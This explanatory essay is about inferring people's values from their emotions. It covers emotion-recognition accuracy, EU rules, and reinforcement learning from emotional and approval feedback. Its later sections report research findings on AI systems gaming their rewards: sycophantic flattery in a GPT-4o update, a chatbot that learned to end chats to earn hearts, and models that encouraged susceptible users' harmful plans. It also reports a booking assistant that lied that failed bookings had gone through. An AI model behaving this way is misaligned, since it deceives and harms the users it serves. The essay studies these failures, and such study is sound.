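Researchers usually measure both values and feelings by asking people to rate them, often in the same questionnaire, so some of the agreement between the two sets of ratings may come from the method. Suppose values and feelings were unrelated, but a fifth of the variation in each set of ratings came from some people's habit of choosing high numbers. The two sets would still have a correlation of .20, which many psychologists would report as a small but real effect.

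People also try to give consistent answers, as the Swiss students may have done when they rated how much they usually enjoyed a subject and how important it was. In the American telephone survey about sleep and pay, 92% of people gave matching answers about happiness and choice, a higher share than in the written surveys. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some respondents found the questions hard to follow by telephone and gave the same answer twice.

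Asking the same person about both happiness and choice can exaggerate the difference between their answers. When Benjamin and colleagues asked some people only about happiness and others only about choice, the average gap between the two was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. Some people apparently assumed that the two questions called for different answers.

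The study of wanted emotions is partly protected against the problem. If the link between values and wanted emotions came only from some people choosing high numbers, it should have weakened considerably once the researchers controlled for how often people said they had those emotions, since the same habit would affect those ratings too. The study still has another problem because its questions overlap in meaning. Someone who says that caring for others is important to her has almost said already that she wants to feel compassion.

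The findings on jobs, homes, hospital visits and the doctors' rankings are stronger because they compare reported feelings with behaviour rather than with another self-rating. But they are about preferences, not values. A comparable test for values would need to measure them without relying on the person's own ratings, perhaps by asking people who know her well or by recording what she gives up when two of her values conflict. For the colleague, that could mean noticing whether she leaves a conversation she is enjoying to be on time for somebody else.

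## How well can machines recognise what a person feels?

The colleague might never mention her anger, but if her company records its meetings, software could estimate how she felt from her face, voice or chat messages. Engineers call this affect recognition. According to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), patent records show that many technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, want information on workers' emotions.

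### Signals, labels, a model and a score

An affect recognition system is trained on signals, such as pixels, sound, heart rate or words, and on labels that somebody has attached to each example, such as "angry" or a pleasantness rating. The system learns to predict the labels from the signals, and its builders then score it on examples that were not used in training.

*Labels and Emotions* (Campolo, 2026) describes how Paul Ekman and a group of computer scientists explained the procedure in 1992, using the simpler task of telling women's faces from men's. A picture of 30 by 30 pixels becomes 900 brightness values, which a neural network turns into a single number that should be 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. The network's settings start out random, so its first outputs are useless. After each output, an algorithm adjusts every setting slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the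 errors level off. Today's systems are far larger, but most still learn in roughly this way. The procedure works just as well with "angry" and "afraid" as the labels.

Ekman had a practical reason to be interested in automation, because trained coders needed about an hour to measure the facial movements in one minute of video. His experiments also suited classifiers. He had asked people to choose a word from a short list for each photograph, and a classifier similarly assigns each image a label from a fixed list.

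Emotion recognition software can assign only the labels it has. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports that in 2005 such software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%, so the software apparently had no label for a thoughtful look or for a subject without feelings, such as a painting.

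Accuracy scores can also mislead. Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025), in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, compare two influential early projects that each recorded bodily signals from one participant. The first was right 81% of the time about which of eight emotions the participant had been trying to feel. The second reported higher accuracy, 90% for valence and 97% for arousal, but it counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the range of ratings that other people had given the same photographs, so its scores don't show how accurately it recognised what its own participant felt.

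### First-person and third-party labels

A high score on an emotion recognition test means that a program agrees with whoever supplied the labels. Labels can come from the person who had the feeling (first-person) or from an observer (third-party). Sometimes only observers can supply them. The faces in *EmoNet-Face* (2025), one such test, are computer-generated, so experts labelled them because there was nobody who could report a feeling.

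Observers' labels also depend on what researchers ask them to label. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out that a sentence can name an emotion, imply what a character feels or stir a feeling in the reader, so two careful annotators may be labelling different things. Researchers often settle disagreements by majority vote. If three annotators call the colleague's message angry and two call it disappointed, the program is trained only on the label "angry".

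*What You Feel Is Not What They See* trained models on podcast speech that observers had labelled, then tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The table shows how well two of the models agreed with observers and with the speakers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| What the model estimated | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
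|---|---|---|
| Arousal, from sound | .48 | .03 |
| Arousal, from words | .11 | .08 |
| Valence, from sound | .42 | .26 |
| Valence, from words | .62 | .32 |

The sound model could partly predict how activated a voice seemed to other people, but it was almost useless for estimating how activated the speakers felt. A model that reproduced the observers' arousal ratings perfectly would have done no better, because those ratings did not agree with the speakers' own (−.04).

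Self-ratings agreed much more closely with observers' ratings in a second set of recordings, in which actors performed conversations and rated their own feelings after watching themselves. Agreement was .56 for arousal and .78 for valence. Actors try to make feelings visible, which probably helped. But the actors were also partly observers when they watched themselves, so their ratings may describe how they looked more than how they felt.

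The most encouraging result comes from a language model that rated how personally significant each monologue was to the speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' own at .8 for monologues it rated 5, but agreement was close to zero for those it rated 1 or 2. If this holds up, machines recognise feelings best when something important is at stake, which is also when a listener most wants to know what someone feels.

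However, people may feel either better or worse than usual when they talk about important things, and a wider spread of feelings makes high agreement easier to reach. The researchers found almost no correlation between significance and valence in the monologues, but very pleasant and very unpleasant topics would cancel out in that correlation, so the problem could still exist.

Typed conversations show a similar gap. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) studied customer service chats and found that participants' own emotion labels agreed with those of outside annotators at about .21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants sometimes reported that none of the available labels fitted, while the annotators never did.

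### Social media posts labelled by their authors

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who had written them in the past year. The writers marked all the emotions expressed in each post, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people also labelled each post, as did five language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of GPT-4 and two of Gemini 1.5.

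Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose an author marks 10 of 100 posts as angry. A model also marks 10, but only 4 of those are posts the author marked. The two agree on those 4 posts and on the 84 that neither marked, or 88% of the total. But if both had picked their 10 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82%, because most posts aren't angry. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

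Across emotions, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 for both people and models, which Li and colleagues call low to fair. A second measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the share of a labeller's answers that match the author's) and recall (the share of the author's answers that the labeller found). In the example, both are 4 out of 10, so F1 is 0.4. The table shows the averages across emotions. Human annotators "similar to the author" shared the author's age group, gender and race.

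| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| People different from the author | .36 | .24 | .28 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |

The models recognised most emotions better than people did, though people similar to the author did as well or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models' labels were no more likely to be right than those of similar people, but the models found more of the emotions that authors had marked. Majority voting may explain part of this. If only one of three people notices that an author is relieved, majority voting discards that person's answer. The models agreed with one another more, so they probably lost fewer answers this way. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race hardly helped.

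Labellers did well when authors expressed their feelings with words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a post that introduced a pet dove called Toki, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many authors also chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional to everyone else.

Li and colleagues asked people what each of their posts *expressed*, so these labels aren't a perfect record of feeling either. Someone who was miserable on holiday but posted a cheerful photograph could correctly label it "joy". Agreement with what people actually felt could well be lower than these figures.

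### Newer models and longer stories

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 stories about emotional events that people had lived through. Those people labelled their own emotions, and five observers per story also labelled the emotions in 500 of the stories.

For unpleasant emotions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the storytellers' labels better than human observers did, with average F1 scores of .63 and .64, compared with .56 for the observers. For pleasant emotions, the observers scored .62 and the two models .56 and .49. But when Sun and colleagues pooled all the pleasant labels instead of averaging story by story, the observers and the two models scored about the same. The models tested tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration.

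These scores are higher than those in Li and colleagues' study, but the models may not have improved by that much. A chatbot helped the storytellers write by asking them questions about the event, so their stories probably explained more than a post about a dove does. The participants all spoke English and lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Both models have successors, which may do better. Even so, no model can reliably recover a feeling that left no trace in the text, such as the fury of an employee who types "no problem, let's start".

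The results are good enough to help sort thousands of customer complaints, but less reassuring for a decision about one person. Someone who carefully reads that person's account has no strong reason to defer to the model, or to assume they understand the person better than the model does.

### Twelve teams and thirty people's bodies

Bodily signals might capture what words and voices leave out. Coles and colleagues organised a competition to test this. Thirty people in Germany watched eight videos, each two to three minutes long, with two each for fear, boredom, relaxation and amusement. They used a joystick to report their valence and arousal continuously while sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, sweating, skin temperature and muscle activity. Twelve teams tried to predict the reports from the signals, using any method they liked.

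All the teams beat random guessing in every test. They beat a second baseline, which always predicted the average rating from the training data, in only 46% of tests. The second baseline is harder to beat. Suppose someone's ratings on a nine-point scale are 4, 5 and 6 equally often. Random guesses would be off by about 2.3 points on average, while a program that always answered 5 would be off by only 0.7. A team whose predictions were off by 1.5 points would beat the random guesses but do worse than this program, which uses no sensor data.

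The organisers split the data into training and test sets in four ways, each used to answer a different question about emotion.

| What the teams had to predict | What researchers use this test to find out |
|---|---|
| People not in the training data | Whether body and feeling are linked in the same way in everyone |
| An emotion not in the training data | Whether the link depends on the emotion |
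| A different video for the same emotion | Whether the link holds in other contexts |
| The later part of each video | Whether the link stays the same during an episode |

If a model predicts well for people it has already seen but badly for new ones, that doesn't by itself show that emotions lack a universal bodily pattern. Some teams got this result, but others using the same data did better on new people. Someone who had read about only one team could have concluded that there is a universal pattern or that there isn't, depending on the team. A model can also fail on new people because 24 people are too few to learn from.

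A model that predicts these participants' reports might still fail completely in another setting, such as a meeting. All 30 participants watched the same videos, so the model could learn that a sudden jump in heart rate comes during a particular frightening scene, and predict what people usually report at that moment.

The 46% figure therefore shows that these methods are unreliable, but bodily signals may still contain information about feelings. The figure also covers only valence and arousal, which usually aren't enough to tell anger from fear.

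### Do the models test theories of emotion or repeat them?

In November 2026, Barrett and colleagues published a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* of machine-learning studies from both sides of the dispute over whether emotions are basic or constructed. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, they found that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples their designers gave them, so the studies had not settled the dispute.

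As in the brain-scan studies, researchers often choose typical examples of each emotion in advance. A program that has to sort them into six groups can't find a different number. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), a reanalysis of brain data, likewise found that different starting assumptions led to very different conclusions.

Researchers who build such models had already argued the other side. Alan Cowen, founder of the emotion-AI company Hume AI, has argued that they need not assume the number of emotion categories. *Semantic Space Theory* (Cowen and Keltner, 2021) proposes using data to establish how many distinct responses people have, whether categories or scales describe them best, and whether they have sharp boundaries. This is the best reply, because researchers who use this method can discover that their own assumptions were wrong.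 Using it, Cowen and Keltner found well over six emotions, with gradual transitions between them.

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) extracted 30 components from the way AI models represent emotional material and compared them with human ratings on 34 emotion categories and 14 scales. The components corresponded mainly to categories, but a single component could cover anxiety, excitement and fear, and many also tracked a scale such as valence. The researchers take this as support for Cowen and Keltner's view.

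Such models learn from human language and pictures, which already contain people's emotion categories, so finding "fear" in a model trained on human writing shows that people write about fear as a category, which neither theory denies. The researchers also report that a model captured the brain's organisation of emotion better than human self-reports did. If so, the model is a better guide to brain activity, but not necessarily to what someone feels.

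The two sides largely agree on what to do next. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data under different theories and including voice, words and context. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025) also favours combining several kinds of signal from realistic situations. In the competition between the twelve teams, design choices were enough to reverse the apparent answer, which supports the review's central point.

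### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. In the Act's recitals, lawmakers expressed serious doubts about the science behind these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so differently at different times. They also cited the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which would remain a reason for the ban even if the technology worked perfectly.

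In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interprets the exceptions to the ban narrowly, so an employer may not monitor employees for general stress or burnout on safety grounds. The ban does not cover systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Under the guidelines, the ban also protects job applicants, and a call centre may track anger in its customers but not in its employees.

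It is less clear how the ban applies to typed text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as her face or voice. The article containing the ban doesn't repeat this condition, but the Commission's guidelines apply it there too. Under the guidelines, software that infers the colleague's anger from *how* she types is illegal at work, but software that infers it from *what* she types is not. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them.

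The distinction makes sense as protection against covert monitoring of bodies, but it doesn't reflect the evidence on accuracy. In the study of monologues, estimates of valence based on words were better than those based on sound, but still agreed only modestly with what speakers reported. An employer could legally analyse a worker's messages for emotion, subject to privacy and employment law, and quite often misjudge what she feels.

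Outside workplaces and schools, biometric emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, organisations using it have had to tell the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement. The Act set the same date for the more demanding requirements on high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those to December 2027 at the latest.

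### What a correct label leaves out

A machine could identify someone's emotion correctly and still mislead whoever uses the result. The news article *Искусственный интеллект и распознавание эмоций* describes an imagined case from a dissertation by Alexandra Prégent at Leiden University. A surgeon is preparing for a difficult operation when a system detects that he is distressed. He is, but about his divorce and his child. The system treats his distress as a risk to his work, so he is taken off the operation and has to explain his private life to his employer.

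He could be labelled "distressed" because he fears the operation, feels guilty about an earlier patient or is worried about a child, and each suggests that something different matters to him. To infer a value, an observer needs to know what the emotion is about and what caused it.

The same is true of the late meeting. Suppose a perfect system reports only that the colleague was angry at quarter past ten. She could have been angry at the late start, at the chair or at a message on her phone, so people who don't care about punctuality would also get this label quite often. If the chance of the label is 0.8 for someone who values punctuality and 0.5 for someone who doesn't, the label raises the probability that she values it from 0.3 to 0.41. Her own sentence, which named the late start, raised that probability to 0.56, even though people don't always say when they are angry.

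Software could use the rest of the recording to guess the cause. Sun and colleagues tested part of this by asking people how they had evaluated the events in their stories, and having models estimate the answers. The best models were slightly more accurate overall than human observers. But the models did worst at estimating how much control the person had, how certain the situation seemed to her, and who was responsible, which is the judgement that separates anger at the chair from disappointment at a short meeting.

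All six models estimated people's evaluations of an event better when they also had each person's own explanation of what it meant to them. Most did worse with explanations they had written themselves than with the story alone, perhaps partly because the models tended to exaggerate the emotions. For now, the best way to improve a machine's guess about why the colleague was angry is to ask her what the event meant to her and give the machine her answer.

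## What happens when an AI system learns what people want from their feelings?

Asking people what an event meant to them takes time. It is quicker to watch how they react to an AI system and train it to do more of whatever seems to please them. Engineers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. It needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did, so the system's builders need a function that scores a person's reaction from their face, tone of voice or typed message. An algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

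The system learns to maximize the average score that a scoring function gives to people's reactions. A high score may mean that the person got something she values, but it may also mean that the function scored her reaction incorrectly, or that she is pleased now and will regret it later. A listener makes such mistakes by accident, but training tends to produce replies that exploit them, because it reinforces a reply that gets a high score by mistake as much as one that deserves it.

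### Teaching with facial expressions

Before chatbots were common, researchers tried using people's facial expressions to train AI systems. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) asked 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam to train a character in a version of the video game Super Mario, and analysed results from 498 of them. Trainers pressed one key when they liked what the character did and another when they didn't. The program learned to predict the trainer's feedback for each action and chose the action it predicted would get the best feedback. The researchers were interested in faces because people give a lot of feedback at first but much less later.

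A camera filmed all the trainers. The researchers told about half of them that their expressions would also train the character, although only the keypresses did. Some trainers also saw a leaderboard comparing them with family or friends. Afterwards, a neural network learned to tell from two seconds of video which key a trainer had pressed. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The network was right 66% of the time for people who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard, and 78% for people who had both. The instruction led people to exaggerate their expressions, so the network did best when the faces were partly deliberate signals.

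Li and colleagues tested whether the character could learn from faces alone by replaying the recorded sessions with the network's predictions in place of the keypresses. In three of the four groups, the character did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, it scored around 10 points, about half what it scored when the feedback was always correctly positive or negative. Even this test was easier than real life, because it used only moments when a trainer had pressed a key, so the network never had to distinguish smiles about the game from other smiles.

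The character's scores also fell partway through training. The researchers noticed that trainers had moved on to harder lessons, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Anyone who judged the training by the score would have misunderstood what those trainers wanted.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the reactions of seventeen people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, but the researchers didn't ask them to teach it and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The method first trains a neural network to predict from an observer's face and head movements which of the three events has happened. A system that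 doesn't know its goal then uses the network to work out from observers' faces how well it is doing.

The network ranked the passenger, roadblock and parked car from best to worst significantly better than chance. This is hard for people too. When six of the researchers tried it with the objects disguised, only one clearly beat chance. In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi used their facial reactions to update its estimates of which objects were good, and it did better than a taxi driving at random in nine of the ten sessions. The network also worked to some extent on a different task, in which a robot sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers pooled the observers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight robot performances had a rank correlation of .70 with the correct ranking.

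Cui and colleagues knew what their observers wanted because they had given them a financial incentive to want it, so they could label every facial expression correctly. No such labels exist for a person watching an assistant draft a letter to her sister. The researchers acknowledge that smiles are ambiguous and that people outside a laboratory are often focused on something other than the machine. They also warn that someone could record people's reactions to political messages without consent and use them to make the messages more persuasive.

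### Simulated moods and real hearts

With language models, researchers can replace the face with text and the person with another model. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on conversations with simulated users, each played by a larger model. Each user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the larger model describes how that user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

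The small model's average score on a test of emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its mathematical ability hardly changed. It praised and empathised with users far more often, but still rarely gave advice or analysed the problem. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. They call the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from reasoning that the simulator writes down.

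But no real people took part in these conversations. The same larger model played the users in both training and testing, so the result mainly shows that the small model learned to raise that simulator's emotion scores. Someone facing eviction may need to know the deadline for objecting more than she needs praise for her strength, but if the simulator rewards praise, a model could learn to leave the deadline out. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the emotion scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about counselling relationships, which is some reassurance, but the correlation might weaken once a model has been trained to raise the score.

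The simulated users' temperament also affects the model's score. When the researchers trained the model with more reserved and demanding users, it scored only 66.4 on the same test. The score of a version that did not write out its reasoning before replying fell from 61.7 to 19.8.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on users of Meta's chatbot, who attach a heart emoji to about one reply in a thousand. They trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart, and combined this prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward used to train the chatbot. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the original.

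The model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model had learned to end chats, sometimes for no reason. When training put less weight on hearts, the number of hearts rose by about 10% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user says the day is going badly. The original reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the reply with a higher predicted chance of a heart ends with a list of resources. Asking fewer questions is an especially bad habit for an assistant that is supposed to find out what a feeling is about.

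### Approval now and on reflection

Suppose people show an assistant their business plans, and it can give either a flattering answer or a candid one. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Answer | Users pleased at once | Users pleased on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80% | 40% |
| Candid | 50% | 70% |

If the assistant flatters a fraction *p* of users and is candid with the rest, the share who are pleased at once is

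0.8*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.3*p*

This rises with *p*, so training on immediate reactions pushes the assistant towards flattering everyone. The share pleased on reflection is 0.7 − 0.3*p*, which falls from 70% to 40% as the assistant goes from always being candid to always flattering. The function measures everyone's feelings correctly, but the assistant still gives the answer that fewer people would be pleased with on reflection.

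Collecting some later reactions might not be enough to fix this. If they make up a fraction *w* of the reward, flattery scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* and candour scores 0.5 + 0.2*w*, so candour scores higher only when *w* is more than a half. If one user in ten comes back to give a second rating and every rating counts equally, *w* is about 0.09, and flattery still scores much higher. For candour to score higher, the builders would have to give each later rating more than ten times the weight of an immediate one.

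"Pleased" could refer to two measurements. An approval rating, such as a thumbs-up, is a judgment of the reply, while an emotion self-report describes the person's own state. A heart reaction is probably somewhere in between. Someone who learns from an assistant that she should have a lump examined may be frightened and still give the answer a thumbs-up. Someone else may enjoy flattery but give it a thumbs-down because she had asked for criticism. Most of the evidence that assistants learn to flatter comes from approval ratings, so it applies to feelings only to the extent that people approve of what makes them feel good.

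The best-known case involved ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. The model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

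OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

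This is what we would expect from the example, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and gave no figures for how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with signs of regret. They used an AI model to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for disempowerment, here meaning that the assistant risks distorting someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, it might write an entire message to a user's partner, which the user then sends word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

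Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than conversations in general. The share was lower than usual when there were signs that someone's judgments or actions really had been distorted, such as a user regretting a message because it didn't sound like her. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly, perhaps because they had not yet found out that they were wrong.

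Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not ask the same people to rate a reply twice, so the study can't show how often people change their minds. Many people who regret something also never return to tell the assistant. But the study does suggest that the gap between immediate and later approval occurs in real conversations.

An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from the information it had about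 them. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose encouragement pleases 90% of susceptible users and 30% of others, while sensible advice pleases 50% and 60%, respectively. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sensible advice pleases 59.8% of users. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else sensible advice pleases 60.6%. Training rewards even this tiny gain, and someone checking a random sample of conversations would probably miss the different treatment of susceptible users.

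Safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they were up to three quarters of the data. A booking assistant had learned to tell customers that failed bookings had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of its training data, it stopped lying but learned to talk customers out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

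Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and their descriptions of the susceptible ones implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The experiments show what training can do if some people reliably reward harmful replies, but not how many people do. A very small minority would be enough to produce these effects, though, and it is quite plausible that one exists.

### Interviews and the moral graph

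Another approach is to ask people what lies behind their reactions. Edelman's method treats each feeling as a sign of something important and relies on a patient human listener. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, used a chatbot in a similar role.

A participant first reads a question that somebody might ask ChatGPT and says how it should respond. The three questions were chosen to be divisive, and one is from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot then asks about the reasons behind the participant's answer, trying to get past slogans and rules to what the participant would pay attention to in handling the situation well. Someone who starts with "tell her to talk to her parents" might turn out to care that the girl has support from people who know her. The chatbot summarises the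 value on a card, with a title and a list of things to pay attention to, and the participant decides whether the card is right.

In the next stage, participants read short stories about a person who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and say whether the person has become wiser. The researchers combine these judgments into a moral graph. Each value is a point, and an arrow runs from one value to another if participants thought moving from the first to the second made someone wiser in that situation. Values rank highest when the arrows tend to lead to them, so a value can rank first even if few people started with it.

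The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked first. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly, although nobody had labelled those people as experts.

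Unlike a thumbs-up, the interviews record why a person reacted as they did and whether they would stand by that reaction after considering an alternative. But the interviews started from opinions about how a chatbot should reply, not from feelings, so the trial doesn't show that people can get from anger to the value behind it. The 89% figures also reflect immediate approval, and people can like a process at the time but later decide that it attributed views to them that they don't hold. The study built the graph but did not train a model on it.

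The interviewer's wording is a bigger worry. An interviewer who asks a frustrated person which way of living feels blocked is assuming that there is one. Barrett and Westlin warn that the words researchers offer can change what people feel, and the same is presumably true of what people value. A chatbot can also write a card that sounds wiser than anything the participant would have said, and she may accept it for that reason. Letting her correct the card protects her from obvious errors, but not from errors that flatter her.

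Such a value may still be hers, because people sometimes recognise what they care about only after someone else has put it into words. One way to test where a value comes from would be to have two interviewers speak to the same people some weeks apart, using differently worded questions. If strangers could match each person's two cards, the values would be coming mainly from the person.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

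An engineer might reply that interviews are unnecessary because people's choices already show what they prefer. Many AI systems that learn from people assume something like

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)])

where *c* is an option, E[*U*(*c*)] is the utility the person expects from it, and *β* measures how consistently she chooses the better option. When *β* is 0, she chooses at random. If she chooses the flattering answer over the candid one 80% of the time and *β* is 1, the model infers that the flattering answer is worth more to her by ln 4, or about 1.39.

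That number doesn't reflect her reasons. One woman may choose the flattering answer because she knows her novel is rough and wants the courage to finish it. Another may believe the praise and be about to quit her job because of it. Both get 1.39, but the second would presumably choose differently if she knew the praise was empty.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values in ways that depend on context and change over time. They also cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behaviour alone can't rule out absurd interpretations, such as that a person always tries to get what she least wants. Observers need assumptions about how people make decisions before they can infer from a choice what someone wants.

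The argument also applies to rewards based on feelings. An emotion score of 85 at the end of a conversation is a single number, like 1.39, and does not show whether the user is relieved, flattered or glad the conversation is over.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. Their case against treating preferences as basic is convincing, but somebody has to decide what a good assistant does when a user asks for flattery, and a standard that overrides her wishes could be paternalistic. Following her preference would at least leave the decision to her. A standard that required the assistant to find out her reasons first, and then let her choose, would avoid most of this paternalism.

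### What an assistant can do with a stated feeling

Suppose the colleague types, "I'm furious that the meeting started late again. Help me write to the chair." An assistant trained on her immediate reaction would probably agree that the chair was rude and draft a sharp message.

A better assistant would accept that she is probably angry and that something mattered to her, but it need not accept that the chair did anything wrong. Sympathy can easily turn into agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to write more warmly. On questions with known answers, including medical ones, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but did not change significantly when the user expressed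 anger.

Models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold and direct mostly did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process probably didn't cause the warm models' worse performance. The researchers changed the models' style and did not use feelings as a reward. The study also can't show whether warmth makes an assistant worse at working out what someone values, because questions about values have no answer key. Its results are still a reason to keep sympathy ("that sounds infuriating") separate from agreement ("you're right").

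The assistant can then ask what the anger is about, for example, "What bothered you most?" This step has the best evidence, because people's own explanations helped the models that Sun and colleagues tested. But the models didn't have to ask for those explanations, so the study doesn't show how good they are at asking, or how many people would find the question annoying. Meta's experience with hearts suggests that an assistant rewarded for immediate reactions may gradually stop asking.

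If her answer is vague, the assistant can offer more than one explanation. It might say, "Is it that people's time got wasted, that the chair didn't apologise, or that you had a train to catch? Or is it something else?" An assistant that considers only one explanation can easily go wrong, as the robot in the coffee example could. If it suggests only one, she may also adopt it. Short lists can steer people's answers too, as they did in the studies of faces, so "something else" has to be a real option. It seems that no one has directly tested whether offering several explanations leads to more accurate conclusions about values.

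Finally, the assistant can check its conclusion with her, but how strongly her answer supports that conclusion depends on how it asks, because people tend to agree with a plausible description of themselves. Her original report raised the probability that she values punctuality to 0.56. Suppose the assistant asks, "So punctuality matters to you?" and that 90% of people who value punctuality would say yes, but so would 60% of those who don't. Her yes would raise the probability only to about 0.66. If the assistant instead offers several readings, and 70% of people who value punctuality would choose punctuality, compared with 15% of the others, her choosing it would raise the probability to about 0.86. These figures are invented.

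The moral graph trial shows that people will confirm values that a chatbot has put into words, but not whether they still hold those values a month later or act on them. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and concluded that aligning AI with human values is an ongoing process between people and systems. The assistant should therefore treat a confirmed value as provisional and tied to the situation it came from. If it stores "values punctuality" after she has one bad morning, it may still be drafting stern messages for her a year later.

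The assistant should also check again when she has calmed down. It can write the message to the chair now and suggest that she reread it after lunch, when she may want to send it as it is, ask for a different meeting time or delete it.
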